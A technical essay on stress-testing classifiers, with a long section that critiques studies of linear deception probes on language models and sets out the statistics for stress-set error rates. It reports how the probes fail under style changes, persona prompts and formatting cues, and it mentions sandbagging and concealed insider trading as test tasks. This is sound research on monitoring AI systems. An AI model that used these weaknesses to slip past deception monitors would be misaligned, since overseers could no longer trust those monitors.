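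When a learning curve levels off below the ceiling, more samples of the same sort won't solve the problem. Instruction probes trained on 300 real conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations. The detailed prompts given to the authoring models had described all six kinds of conversation. Checkervarty attributes part of the shortfall to synthetic conversations that imitate the real ones poorly.

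### Transfer between kinds of conversation

Checkervarty tested whether instruction probes need more samples because each kind of instruction failure is harder to learn. It trained probes on samples of a single kind and tested them on the matching evaluation set. The median half-gain size was similar for all three concepts, between 7 and 11 synthetic samples. The concepts differed in how much training on one kind of sample helped with the other kinds.

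The transfer measure is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on samples of the other kinds. The table gives medians.

| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only (synthetic) | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed (synthetic) | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain kept without the matching kind (synthetic) | 95% | 90% | 67% |
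| Transfer, synthetic to synthetic | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transfer, synthetic to evaluation sets | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Transfer, real to real | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A high-stakes probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation could recognise the others almost perfectly, so samples of one kind could replace samples of another. Instruction probes needed samples of nearly every kind. This difference explains most of the extra data that instruction probes need. Comparing half-gain sizes on a logarithmic scale, Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap to this difference with synthetic samples and 66% with real ones.

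Checkervarty also gives a rule for estimating how many more samples a mixture needs than a single kind would. If a concept has K kinds and a transfer score of t, the multiplier is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − t).

R is 1 when transfer is perfect and rises to K when transfer is at chance (0.5), as if each kind had to be learned separately. For instruction with real samples, the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41, or 5.1, close to the measured median of 4.7. With synthetic samples it gives 3.0, but the measured value is 6.3. The rule is a rough guide for planning a data set, and the ranking behind it is based on only three concepts.

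The synthetic transfer scores overstate how well the probes transfer. The high-stakes probes scored 0.98 on other synthetic conversations but 0.80 on the evaluation sets. Part of the 0.98 may come from patterns that an authoring model repeats in every kind of conversation it writes. Surface cues could also help explain why high-stakes probes transfer best. Words such as "emergency" can signal high stakes in many settings, whereas the instruction sets and three of the four harmful sets contain paired replies to the same request, so the topic can't help a probe tell the replies apart.

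### What ceilings and transfer can tell apart

A high ceiling means that the probe can learn the target labels when it has examples of the target kind. If its transfer score from other kinds is low, its errors probably come from something missing in the examples of those kinds. A low ceiling suggests that the probe can't do the task from those activations, or that too many labels are random mistakes.

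The ceiling has to be measured on the same language model as the failing probe. Checkervarty reports that instruction-following was not learnable with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With detailed prompts, increasing the training set from 10 to 590 samples raised AUROC by only 0.06. But the reported ceilings are for Gemma, so we can't rule out that a probe on the Llama model would do well if it were trained on real conversations.

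A high ceiling also doesn't prove that a probe learned the intended concept. In one of the six instruction sets, every reply that failed to follow the instruction was a templated refusal, so a probe could score well by recognising refusals. Probes trained on the real samples from that set scored close to chance on the other five. The training data may have lacked other kinds of instruction failure, or the probes may have learned a spurious cue specific to that set. The six sets may also be better described as six different tasks that share a name.

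Labelling differences cause a similar problem. One of the harmful sets, Ant-HH, consists of chat replies from data published by Anthropic. Probes trained on 590 synthetic samples averaged an AUROC of 0.74 on it, although its ceiling must be at least 0.93, since the average ceiling for the four sets is 0.984 and none can exceed 1. Some of this gap may come from the labels rather than from missing coverage. When Claude Opus 5 audited the labels, it rejected about a sixth of those it examined, mostly because they seemed to describe the user's request and not the reply. A probe trained on Ant-HH can learn that pattern, which raises the ceiling, but a probe trained to judge replies would be marked wrong on such samples even when it judged the reply correctly.

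High transfer is stronger evidence about the training data than low transfer. If a probe trained only on chats, with no other help, classifies agent instructions correctly, then chats were enough to teach the task. If it fails, another type of probe might still succeed with the same data, so the failure doesn't prove that the data were insufficient.

For the invented classifier, the tester could start with cross-validation on the 500 agent instructions, keeping prompts from the same template in the same fold. Suppose a fresh classifier of the same design gets 8% error. The design can then learn these labels, and random labelling mistakes can't explain most of the original 50% error. Next, the tester could take several other designs built on the same pretrained language model and train them on only the original chat messages. If one of them gets 12% error on the agent instructions, and the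 labels follow the same rule as the training items, then the training data and the pretrained model together contained enough information to label most of these prompts correctly. Most of the original classifier's errors on them would then be generalisation failures. If every design stays near 50%, missing coverage becomes more likely, but an untried design might still have succeeded.

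## Deception probes as a worked case

Deception probes use a language model's activations to predict whether it is being dishonest. They often score almost perfectly on new examples of the kind they were trained on and much worse on others. Researchers disagree about why. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) blamed one such drop entirely on narrow training data, because probes with more varied training data did much better. But in the preprint's results, most of the improvement came before the training data changed.

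### How a deception probe is made

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations (h), for every token. A linear probe turns the activations from one layer into a score, w·h + b, where a higher score means deception is more likely. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b by logistic regression on examples labelled honest or deceptive. The activations for a reply also carry information about the text before it, including any instruction to lie.

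Several later studies build on a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message, tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, so only the instruction differs. They also leave out the reply's last five tokens. The probe might receive "The blue whale is the" without the next word, "largest" or "smallest", so it has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

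Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the same pair of prompts on a smaller language model, Gemma 2 9B, averaged an AUROC of only 0.689 across ten data sets.

Kumar let the models write their own replies. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give a false answer. Kumar read the activations at the last token of each reply, fitted a probe at every layer and used the best layer after the first 30%.

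To test the probes, Kumar added a sentence to the system prompt asking for one of eight writing styles, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other seven styles were Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Each test had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The table shows AUROC by model size, in billions of parameters.

| Model | Clean data | Mean under eight styles | Range across styles |
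|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499–0.820 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542–0.865 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566–0.672 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429–0.544 |

The probes were nearly perfect on clean data, but when the prompts included a style instruction, the probe for the largest model did no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned differences in style between honest and deceptive replies, and that larger models erase those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

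There is some evidence against this explanation. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored about 0.48 to 0.56 on the clean data, so the honest and deceptive replies had few vocabulary differences that a new style could remove. They could still have differed in ways that word frequencies don't capture.

### Transfer below chance

Kumar also trained and tested probes on two other kinds of deception. In one, the model plays a character who has to deceive someone. In the other, its answer contradicts what it appears to believe. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on the kind it was trained on, but most did badly on the others.

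| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → factual lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → factual lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
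| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means that the probe usually scored honest replies above deceptive ones. With 200 replies of each kind, an uninformative probe would get an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests, so this probe's scores reflect a real difference between the two groups, but in the opposite direction from its training data. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, but we would need labels from the new data to know that they should be reversed, and the reversed probe would fail on the original kind of deception.

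von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found one cue that can cause such a reversal. They told a model to put its answer in square brackets, asked for 7 + 6, and compared the replies "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer disobeys the formatting instruction and the false answer obeys it. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design mostly rated the false answers as more honest, with an AUROC of 0.170 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.074 on Gemma 3 27B.

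The training pairs may explain this. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the pairs use true statements, which obey an instruction to be honest and disobey an instruction to be dishonest. Obedience therefore correlates with the "honest" label, although leaving out the last five tokens should hide some of this correlation.

Natarajan and colleagues saw something similar on a data set in which models are under pressure to contradict facts they know. Their probe with the default prompts scored 0.374. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

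Obedience can't explain Kumar's results as easily, because the models usually obeyed both instructions in that training data. The cue that reversed between factual lies and contradicted beliefs is still unknown.

Kumar also checked whether the probes transferred badly because each kind of deception is easiest to read at a different layer. When Kumar retrained each probe at the best layer for the new kind of deception, mean AUROC fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 for the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 for the 27B model. Kumar concluded that the choice of layer did not explain the poor transfer.

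But the starting figures of 0.711 and 0.602 are supposed to come from the same probes as the transfer results above, which average 0.575 for the 12B model and 0.418 for the 27B model. These discrepancies are larger than any layer effect Kumar was trying to measure. Until someone explains them, the check is weak evidence about layers.

### Where the recovery came from

Kumar tested whether narrow training data caused the collapse under new styles by adding replies in four styles (pirate, academic, robotic and poetic) to the training data for the probes on the 4B and 27B models. The new probes averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on the four styles left out of training. Kumar concluded that the greater fragility of probes on larger models was "entirely a training-distribution artifact".

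The original 27B probe averaged 0.485 on those four styles, but it was tested at layer 27, while the probe trained with added styles was tested at layer 34. The change of layer could therefore account for some of the large apparent improvement. Kumar also tested a layer-34 probe trained only on the original, unstyled data. The table gives mean AUROC on the four held-out styles.

| 27B model | Original training data | Four styles added |
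|---|---|---|
| Original test, layer 27 | 0.485 | Not reported |
| Later test, layer 34 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The total improvement was 0.498. Of this, 0.436 (88%) came with the change of layer or some other difference in the later test, and the added styles contributed the remaining 0.062.

The results for the 4B model have a similar discrepancy. With the original training data, its probe averaged 0.778 on the held-out styles in the original test and 0.916 in the later one. Adding styles to the training data then raised the average to 0.979, so about two thirds of the total improvement came before that change. Kumar reports no change of layer for the 4B model, so something else may have differed between the two tests, and it may have affected the 27B results too.

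The results for individual styles also suggest that something else changed. In the original test, robotic replies were the hardest style for the probes on both models (AUROC 0.542 for 4B and 0.429 for 27B). In the later test, without any added styles, they were among the easiest (0.993 and 0.998). A general improvement in the probes wouldn't obviously explain that change in ranking.

The larger model's disadvantage had also disappeared before Kumar added any styles, so the added styles can't be what removed it. In the later test, the probes with the original training data averaged 0.916 for the 4B model and 0.921 for the 27B model.

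The preprint's limitations section acknowledges the change of layer for the 27B model. Kumar argues that comparing the two probes at layer 34 is still valid because only their training data differ. This is correct, and the comparison is evidence that the added styles helped, closing 78% of the gap between 0.921 and a perfect score. But it doesn't show that narrow training data caused the original drop to 0.485.

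The table lacks a score for a probe trained with added styles at layer 27. If that probe scored about 0.98, more varied data alone would fix the problem, although changing the layer alone would fix most of it too. If it stayed near 0.5, the layer would be the main cause. To rule out other differences between the tests, a researcher should fit all four probes in the table to activations from the same replies.

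The choice of layer may matter so much partly because probes at most layers perform almost equally well on clean data. Past the first 30% of layers, every probe scored above 0.996 on this data. When Kumar resampled it to estimate the uncertainty in the best layer of the 27B model, the 95% interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62 layers. Probes at different layers can therefore score almost the same on ordinary data but very differently on a stress test, like the training runs that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

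Kumar says the new layer was selected during the training with added styles, so the styled replies may have influenced the choice. If so, more varied data did help, but mostly by leading to a better choice of layer rather than better probe weights.

Results from other studies differ on how much the layer usually matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, layer, factual statements and choice of tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the layer only 2.7%, so an effect of 0.436 from the layer alone seems unlikely. However, they compared only three layers, and the layer's share would have been larger if they had tried a narrower range of prompts.

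von Klinski and colleagues found that the effect of the layer depended on the test. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. Moving the probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 when true and false answers came with different system prompts. When the prompts were the same, the AUROC was 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22.

### Lying, or being told to lie

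Even a probe that works in every style may not be detecting lies. In Kumar's factual data, 29% to 41% of the replies labelled "deceptive" contained the correct answer, because the model had failed or declined to lie. Kumar scored these replies separately from the successful lies. For the 27B model, AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it hadn't, and for the 4B model it was 0.998 and 0.999.

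A perfect lie detector could not have achieved these scores. Suppose it gave every lie a high score and every true answer the same low score. For the 27B model, 61.6% of the replies labelled "deceptive" were lies, and the detector would rank all of these above the honest replies. The other 38.4% were as true as the honest replies and would tie with them, and each tie counts as half. The detector's AUROC would be 0.616 + 0.384 × 0.5, or about 0.81. The probe's near-perfect score is therefore evidence that it was detecting something other than lies, most likely the instruction to deceive.

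The check for lies looked only for the exact wording of the reference answer, so it counted a reply that set the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie when the reference answer was "WWII". Errors like this change the percentages, but they can't explain why the probe separated honest replies from "deceptive" ones that were also true.

In the style tests, every honest prompt began "Answer honestly" and every deceptive one began "Deliberately give a false answer". The prompts for the four training styles used the same two sentences, so the probe could have done well on the held-out styles by recognising the effect of those sentences, without learning anything about lies. Testing it with differently worded instructions would help rule this out.

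Natarajan and colleagues interpret the signal in such probes as the model's intent to deceive. Kumar accepts that this is possible but thinks the equal scores for lies and true answers favour recognition of the prompt. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that has been told to lie usually also intends to. The difference matters for a monitor because a model that decided to deceive on its own would have no instruction to lie in its prompt.

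A better test puts true and false answers after the same prompt, a control Kumar's data lacked. Von Klinski and colleagues built such a test with 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected false answers from models playing a persona and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. They then placed both answers after the persona's prompt and measured the activations again.

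On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design fell from 0.862 with the original prompts to 0.438 with the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, it fell from 0.947 to 0.613. Inserting replies the model wouldn't have written itself could have caused the drop, so the researchers also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The probe's AUROC on Llama was 0.819 in that test, so the inserted text was not the main cause.

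### Changing the data or the probe

Other experiments provide better evidence that training data can be the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. They then added training questions where following the system prompt meant giving the wrong answer, for example "always answer with No" before asking whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe had to learn that "Yes" was honest even though it disobeyed the instruction.

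On Llama, AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the brackets test. The old and new probes both used layer 20 and the same token, so the difference must come from the training data. The added examples were designed to break the link between honesty and obedience, so this result doesn't show that just any variety would help. The new probe also had weak spots, such as a score of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for a persona from the world of Harry Potter.

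Choosing different features can also improve a probe without new training items. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained layer-15 probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 231 role-play replies and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. In one trading task the model reports on its trades, and in the other it is asked to confirm that it used no inside information.

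They described the activations by their principal components, the independent directions in which the training activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. They kept the first 100 and looked for a smaller set that would transfer better.

| Probe | Trading report | Trading confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all features | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the target task, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

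In one experiment, a search added whichever component most improved performance on the target task. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data, but with between 8 and 15 components on average, it scored 0.929 on trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. So the role-play data could support a much better probe, but the search used labels from the target task, which a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have.

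Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose the components without those labels. They showed the language model GPT-5-mini the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it to rate how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search result. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25%. The confirmation task was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it.

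At least some of the original probe's errors were therefore avoidable with the same role-play data, though GPT-5-mini also contributed outside knowledge about deception. The study covers only one language model and one training set. We don't know how well its method would work on Kumar's style tests.

The study also casts doubt on another of Kumar's conclusions, that no single direction represents deception. Kumar based this on probes that used only the largest principal component, which scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on clean data. But every linear probe uses a single direction, w, and Kumar's full probes scored at least 0.998. The lower scores show only that the direction of greatest variation is not the one that best separates the replies. Yoo and Skapars likewise found that a component's variance did not predict its usefulness. The poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence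 against a universal direction.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) more directly compares adding training data with changing the probe's design. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, worked well on short prompts but missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. The researchers tried adding long prompts to its training data. They also tried a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so that the rest of a long prompt doesn't average out a short harmful passage.

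| Probe | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No long prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Long prompts added | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Ten-token windows | No long prompts | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Either the new training data or the new design closed almost the whole gap. If Kramár and colleagues had tried only one, they might have blamed the failure on narrow training data or on the old design, depending on which they changed. Training on long prompts was also 22 times as expensive as using the new design.

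Neither change fully solved the problem of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. The original attention probe missed 36% of these attacks, the one trained on long prompts missed 29%, and the new design missed 26%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly.

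## What a stress-set score does and does not support

The invented classifier got 375 of its 1,000 stress prompts wrong. People might cite that result to show that the classifier has a fault, that it's wrong more than a third of the time, that a rival product is better, or that it never learned what "high-stakes" means. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
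|---|---|
| The classifier can fail | One wrong answer on a prompt whose label someone has checked |
| It fails on about 37.5% of prompts like these | An account of how the author produced the prompts, and an interval that allows for near-copies |
| It will fail at some given rate in use | The error rate for each kind of request and the share of each kind in use |
| Another classifier is better | Both classifiers' answers to the same prompts, which nobody chose because one of them failed |
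| It fails for a particular reason | A comparison in which only the suspected cause changes |
| It is safe to use | Evidence about its users, the cost of its errors and what else would catch them |

### One failure, and a failure rate

The classifier has a fault if it rates even one prompt like "Delete the only copy of the patient records" as low-stakes, no matter how many other prompts the tester tried first. The tester should still reread the prompt and its label.

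The classifier's error rate on those 1,000 prompts is exactly 37.5%. It is an estimate only when we apply it to other prompts the same author could have written in the same way. For example, the classifier got 250 of the 500 agent instructions wrong, an error rate of 50%. If these prompts are independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 46% to 54%.

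Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the interval. If each template has m prompts and the correlation between results within a template is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With ten templates of 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so the 500 prompts are as informative as about 46 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 36% to 64%. This is still slightly too narrow, because ten templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates differ. Using the t distribution accounts for this and widens the interval to 33–67%.

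Writing more prompts from the same ten templates would add little precision, because even an unlimited number would give only as much as 50 independent prompts. Using 500 prompts, five from each of 100 templates, would narrow the interval to 44–56%.

Testers don't have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that uses the results themselves:

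SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of prompts, s_ic is the score on prompt i in cluster c (such as a template), and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of prompts in the same cluster, and it is large when the two scores in a pair tend to be on the same side of the average.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the unclustered one on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, two reading tests with several questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so the 0.2 in the invented example is not extreme.

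Repeating a prompt doesn't add independent evidence about other prompts either. Miller's threefold difference came from different questions about shared passages, although *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. The same correction applies in both cases.

### Projecting the error rate to use

Few companies receive requests in the proportions of a stress set. To estimate the error rate in use, we multiply the error rate for each kind of request by its share in use and add the results:

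R_use = Σ_k d_k r_k,

where d_k is the share of kind k and r_k is the classifier's error rate on it. The table applies the invented classifier's stress-set error rates to two possible mixes of 10,000 requests.

| Kind of request | Error rate | Mix with 1% new: requests | Errors | Mix with 10% new: requests | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 4% | 9,000 | 360 | 8,100 | 324 |
| Indirectly worded | 39% | 900 | 351 | 900 | 351 |
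| Absent from training | 50% | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| All | – | 10,000 | 761 (7.6%) | 10,000 | 1,175 (11.8%) |

Both totals are far below the 37.5% error rate on the stress set. In the first mix, the new kind of request accounts for fewer errors than either of the others, although its error rate is the highest. Moving one percentage point of requests from plain to new adds 0.46 percentage points to the total error rate. A company that expects to add a software agent therefore needs to know how much of its traffic the agent will produce.

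The projection works only if the error rate for each kind of request stays the same in use. Real requests of each kind must resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the classifier, and the classifier, score threshold and labeling rule must stay the same. Indirect requests may not meet this condition, since their error rate was 25% in the ordinary test and 39% in the stress set. If the author had discarded indirect drafts that the classifier got right, 25% would be the better estimate for real use, and the first projection would fall from 7.6% to about 6.4%.

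The balance of labels within each kind can matter even more. Suppose half the agent instructions in the stress set are high-stakes, and the classifier misses 80% of those while raising false alarms on 20% of the others. Its error rate is 50%. If only 5% of agent instructions in use are high-stakes, the error rate there is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. If the classifier instead missed 20% and raised false alarms on 80%, its error rate would still be 50% on the stress set but 77% in use. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately, then estimate the error rate in use by weighting the miss rate by the share of instructions that are high-stakes there and the false-alarm rate by the share that are not.

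If the prompts are independent and the company knows its mix of requests exactly, the 95% interval for the 7.6% projection is about 5% to 10%. Almost all of this sampling error comes from plain requests, because they make up 90% of use and the stress set has only 200 of them. Adding the 800 plain requests from the ordinary test, where the error rate was also 4%, narrows the interval to about 6.4% to 8.8%. The stress set is most useful here for the kinds of request that the ordinary test lacks.

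The company also has to estimate the mix of requests. If it sorts 1,000 logged requests and finds that ten are agent instructions, the new kind, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the projected error varies by about 0.6 points. Once the classifier is running, the company can also label a random sample of real requests. A sample of 1,000 could measure a 7.6% error rate to within about 1.6 points, without assuming that stress prompts resemble real ones. But it would contain only about ten agent instructions, too few to measure their error rate.

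### Weak groups found after looking

Testers often group the results by topic or wording and report the group with the highest error rate. Choosing the group after seeing the results exaggerates its error rate. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 25% on each of 20 topics, and the test has 25 independent prompts per topic. The worst topic will show an error rate of about 42% on average. On new prompts, that topic's error rate would average 25%.

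*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for a similar problem with software agents. An agent's workflow determines when it plans, uses tools or checks its work. A team may pick the workflow with the best average on a benchmark and then search the same results for kinds of task on which its advantage disappears. Luck can affect both the choice of workflow and the weakness the search finds.

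Their procedure separates the search from the test.

1. Divide the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all repeated runs of a task together. Write down the planned claims, the permitted search rules and the statistical thresholds.
2. Use the discovery results to find a rule that weakens the winning workflow's advantage. The rule gives each task a weight based only on features known before the run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. Reject rules that put too much weight on a few tasks or change the mix of tasks too much.
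3. Fix the chosen rule. Resample the discovery tasks and repeat the search to see whether it produces a similar rule.
4. Apply the fixed rule to the confirmation tasks and compare the workflows again. Calculate bounds that allow for all the planned claims together.
5. Give every planned claim one of five statuses. It is "confirmed" or "not confirmed" if the rule passes all the checks. It is "failed discovery" if the search finds no acceptable rule, "failed feasibility" if the confirmation tasks can't support the rule, and "abstained" if the rule is too unstable to reuse.

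In a simulation with a sample size of 1,000, 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.6% of trials when the search and the estimate used separate data, and in 91.6% when they used the same data. The drop was modest, but the search covered only 19 candidate rules.

Xu and colleagues then ran the procedure on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools while dealing with a simulated user. They put 40 tasks in each set. The simplest workflow, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. "Plan + Verifier" adds planning and checks by a model, and "Confirmation Gate" asks for approval before irreversible actions. They ran each of the three workflows twice on every task, for 480 runs per model.

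With the language model Qwen3-8B, Plan + Verifier succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than ReAct on the discovery tasks (three more successes in 80 runs), but the two did equally well on the confirmation tasks. Of the ten planned claims, two were labelled "not confirmed" and eight "abstained". The most stable search rule had a stability score of 0.37, below the required 0.60. With Qwen2.5-7B, the discovery results favoured Confirmation Gate, which was 2.5 points ahead of ReAct on the confirmation tasks. The uncertainty was too large to confirm a benefit, and none of the other claims passed either.

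These results don't show that the workflows perform equally well. For Qwen3-8B, the zero difference had a standard error of 7.9 points, so a gain of 3.75 points is still plausible. Xu and colleagues simulated how often their procedure would detect a ten-point effect with 40 confirmation tasks and an effective sample size of 20, which is close to that of their most heavily weighted comparisons. Using the more cautious of two statistical methods, they detected the effect in 3.9% of trials. The rate rose to 40% with 200 tasks and an effective sample size of 100. In a separate check with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the full procedure found and confirmed the weakness in 64.6% of trials.

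Xu and colleagues stress that repeating the same tasks with new random seeds can't replace new tasks. They also found that normal-distribution bounds were too narrow with 40 tasks. Bounds meant to hold for all ten claims 95% of the time did so in only 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations. Bounds from a more cautious method based on the t distribution held in 96.4% to 97.6%.

A search can also detect a real weakness without isolating the questions it affects. In another experiment, the researchers took a model's results on 1,001 law questions, chose a group of 40 jurisprudence questions, and changed 70% of the model's correct answers in that group to wrong ones. The search rule detected the harm and gave high weight to every question in the group. But fewer than half of the questions with the highest weights were from the group, and resampling produced different rules, so the status was "abstained".

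A researcher could look for weak topics in half of the invented stress set's templates and test them on the other half. With ten templates of agent instructions, that leaves only five for the test, so writing new templates for the suspected topic would be better. The researcher should define the topic before the second test, write new prompts that fit the definition, and report the result even if the weakness disappears.

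### Which predictor is better

Two predictors should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for both. If we compare their answers prompt by prompt, that shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 SE_A SE_B r),

where r is the correlation between their scores on individual prompts. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 50% and 44% on 500 independent prompts. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from just below zero to about 12 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. Miller recommends reporting paired differences whenever possible, and clustered prompts need the same correction as before.

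One classifier may score clearly higher than another on the stress set and still perform worse in use. The next table adds a second invented classifier, which does better than the first on new requests but slightly worse on plain ones.

| Classifier | Plain | Indirect | New | Stress set | Use, 1% new | Use, 10% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 39% | 50% | 37.5% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Second | 6% | 39% | 30% | 27.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% |

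The second classifier scores almost 10 points higher on the stress set. In use, it is better only if there is more than one new request for every ten plain ones.

Yet early research on new test sets found remarkably stable rankings. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, published in 2018, researchers tested 30 image classifiers on the replicated test set of about 2,000 photographs. Every classifier did worse than on the original test. The best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and the weakest from 82.0% to 68.9%. But none moved more than four places in the ranking, and a straight line described the results well:

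new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5 percentage points.

A one-point lead on the original test therefore became a lead of about 1.6 points on the new one.

The researchers suggested a simple way this could happen. Suppose both test sets mix easy and hard images, and every classifier's error rate is κ times as high on the hard ones. If a classifier has error rate e on easy images and a fraction h of the images are hard, its total error rate is e(1 − h + hκ). Increasing h multiplies every classifier's error rate by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. The real results fit this only roughly, since error rates rose by a factor of 1.7 for the weakest classifier and about 3 for some of the strongest. The second invented classifier doesn't fit it at all, because its error rate rises much less on new requests than the first one's.

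*Accuracy on the Line* extended the finding in 2021 to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of image data. It converted accuracies to the probit scale, which expresses them as positions on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). On that scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation on the CIFAR-10 replication and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The relationship was much weaker for some other changes in the data. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

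The paper also gives a theoretical reason for caution about designed tests. In its simplified model of the data, the straight line appears when the change in the data is independent of the models being tested, but it can disappear when someone who knows the models chooses the change. The CIFAR-10 replication team ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. In contrast, people who write prompts against a live model, or keep only the prompts it fails, use knowledge of that model to choose the change. The unstable rankings after adversarial filtering are consistent with this theory.

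The relationship sometimes reverses, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Using the tissue images, they retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. Within most networks, longer training slightly raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new hospital's images. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together at a single length of training. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five further data sets. They also cite published results on three stress sets for premise–hypothesis pairs, where models with better ordinary scores did worse.

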